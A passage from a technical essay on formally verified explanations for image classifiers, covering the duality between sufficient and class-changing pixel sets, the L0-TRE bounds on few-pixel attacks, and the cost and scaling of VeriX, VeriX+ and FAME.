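The convolutional network had the smaller explanations on digits but the larger ones on the other two datasets, so these figures don't support a general claim about convolution and density. All six networks had ordinary training. The adversarial comparison, which matters most for the question about ResNet-50 and VGG-16, exists only for the fully connected digit network.

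### Sufficient sets and class-changing sets

A set of pixels is class-changing if changing only those pixels, each by at most $\varepsilon$, can change the label. It is the verified counterpart of a deletion set. The pixels altered in any adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ form such a set.

Every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every class-changing set. To prove this, suppose a sufficient set $A$ and a class-changing set $D$ have no pixel in common. Because $D$ is class-changing, some image $x'$ with a different label differs from $x$ only inside $D$, by at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. Since $A$ and $D$ don't overlap, $x'$ has the original values on $A$. But $A$ is sufficient, so $x'$ must have the original label, which is a contradiction.

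*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves the stronger result that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a pixel with every minimal class-changing set, and that the same holds with the two kinds swapped. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva connected explanations with adversarial examples in 2019, but their result is for explanations defined over all inputs and doesn't carry over directly to explanations of a single image.

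In the four-pixel example, the minimal sufficient sets are {4} and {2, 3}. A class-changing set must include pixel 4 and either pixel 2 or pixel 3, so the minimal ones are {2, 4} and {3, 4}, with possible losses of 7 and 8 points respectively.

For ordinary masks, this duality needs the assumption that showing more of the image never hurts the prediction. That assumption always holds here, because a free pixel may keep its original value, and fixing it at that value only removes the attacker's other options.

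As with an OR of separate patch groups, an attacker has to change at least one pixel in every verified explanation. If $k$ explanations share no pixels, the attacker has to change at least $k$ pixels. Ten separate explanations of 70 pixels each therefore rule out every attack within $\varepsilon$ that changes fewer than ten pixels, while a single explanation of seven pixels doesn't by itself rule out a one-pixel attack.

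### Counting the pixels an attacker needs

*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) estimates the fewest pixels an attacker must change if each can take any value. The paper's tool, L0-TRE, computes both lower and upper bounds on this number, whereas a deletion set gives only an upper bound.

L0-TRE tries several values for each pixel and records the largest drop in confidence. It then applies these changes, most damaging first, until the label changes, and undoes any that were unnecessary. The number of changes left is the upper bound. For the lower bound, it checks whether any single pixel can change the label, then any pair, then any group of three. A 14×14 image has 196 pixels, 19,110 pairs and over 1.2 million groups of three, so the search soon becomes impractical. The guarantee also assumes a limit on how fast the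 network's output can change between the tested values.

On 5,300 digits of this size, the estimate settled at an average of 2.1 pixels. Ruan and colleagues also applied the single-pixel search to five ImageNet networks, using one photograph. The estimates ranged from 2 pixels for AlexNet, the most vulnerable, to 15 for VGG-16, the most robust, with ResNet-50 in between. AlexNet's upper and lower bounds met, so its figure is exact under the tool's assumptions. VGG-16's bounds had not met, so its figure is the midpoint between them. If the lower bound was 1, for instance, the upper bound was 29, and the true number could be anywhere in that range.

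L0-TRE also draws a map in which changing a brighter pixel can do more damage to the prediction. AlexNet's map had a large bright area, while VGG-16's had no vulnerable areas. The less robust network therefore had the denser map here, whereas VGG-16 had the denser maps in the FGVis comparison. Both results are compatible with VGG-16 being more robust to changes in a few pixels, because FGVis marks the pixels in an explanation and L0-TRE marks those where a single change does the most harm. Su and colleagues found AlexNet harder to fool with small changes across the whole image, so which network is more robust depends on the attack, and one photograph is very little evidence about either network.

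### What a proof buys and what it costs

A proof covers every combination of changes within the limit, including the ones an attacker would choose, while random tests cover only a sample. Wu and colleagues compared VeriX's verified explanations with those of Anchors, a method that looks for image segments that nearly always preserve the label in random tests. When they overlaid each Anchors explanation on 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations kept their label every time. This comparison overstates VeriX's advantage, because VeriX explanations are guaranteed only for changes within $\varepsilon$, which is a much easier test than replacing the background with another image.

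The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Answering a single solver query is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in all cases. Finding the smallest explanation is harder still. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that, for an input with $n$ features, it is intractable even to guarantee a set within a factor of slightly less than $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest. VeriX and VeriX+ therefore compute minimal sets, whose size depends on the order in which they check the pixels.

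Earlier exact methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLU units. Huang and Marques-Silva reached 300 by using a robustness tool as the solver, though their networks had only five inputs. VeriX handled images, but explaining one traffic sign on a small convolutional network took about 3.6 hours with an exact solver and $\varepsilon$ at 3%. VeriX+ tests pixels in batches and reduced the average time for its convolutional digit network from 439 seconds to 42.

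*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) does most of the work without the exact solver. Its program calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel can reduce the lead, and frees a whole batch if the limits add up to less than the lead, similar to the sums in the four-pixel example. It then restricts how many more pixels may vary at once, which gives tighter limits, and repeats the process. The pixels in a batch must be tested together because pixels that are harmless individually can change the label in combination. In the example, any one of the four pixels could be free alone, but not all four at once.

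On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME found explanations of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+. On the fully connected network, FAME's explanations were slightly larger, at 333 pixels compared with 313 for VeriX+.

The same experiments show that small differences in explanation size should be treated with caution. When Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ on its original digit networks at the same $\varepsilon$, the explanations averaged 280 and 160 pixels, more than 50% above the sizes in the VeriX+ paper. Different images or solver settings may explain this gap, which is larger than the 27.64% reduction after adversarial training. A comparison between networks therefore has to use the same images and settings.

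FAME also produced explanations for ResNet-2B, a small adversarially trained network with two residual blocks, on CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. With $\varepsilon$ at 2/255, a single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes, which reduced the explanation from over 99% of the image to 53% without changing the network. The paper reports only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, even though its later steps can only free more, so the averages may cover different images. At this scale, the size of an explanation still depends heavily on how tight the calculated bounds are.

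ResNet-50's first layer produces 802,816 values, compared with 2,048 in ResNet-2B, and its input has 49 times as many pixels. Bassan and colleagues explain predictions on ImageNet without proving that the sets are sufficient. They train a network to output a sufficient set along with its prediction, and can use attacks during training to look for changes outside the set that alter the label. Training also penalises large sets, so their density depends partly on the weight of the penalty, as it does for an optimised mask.
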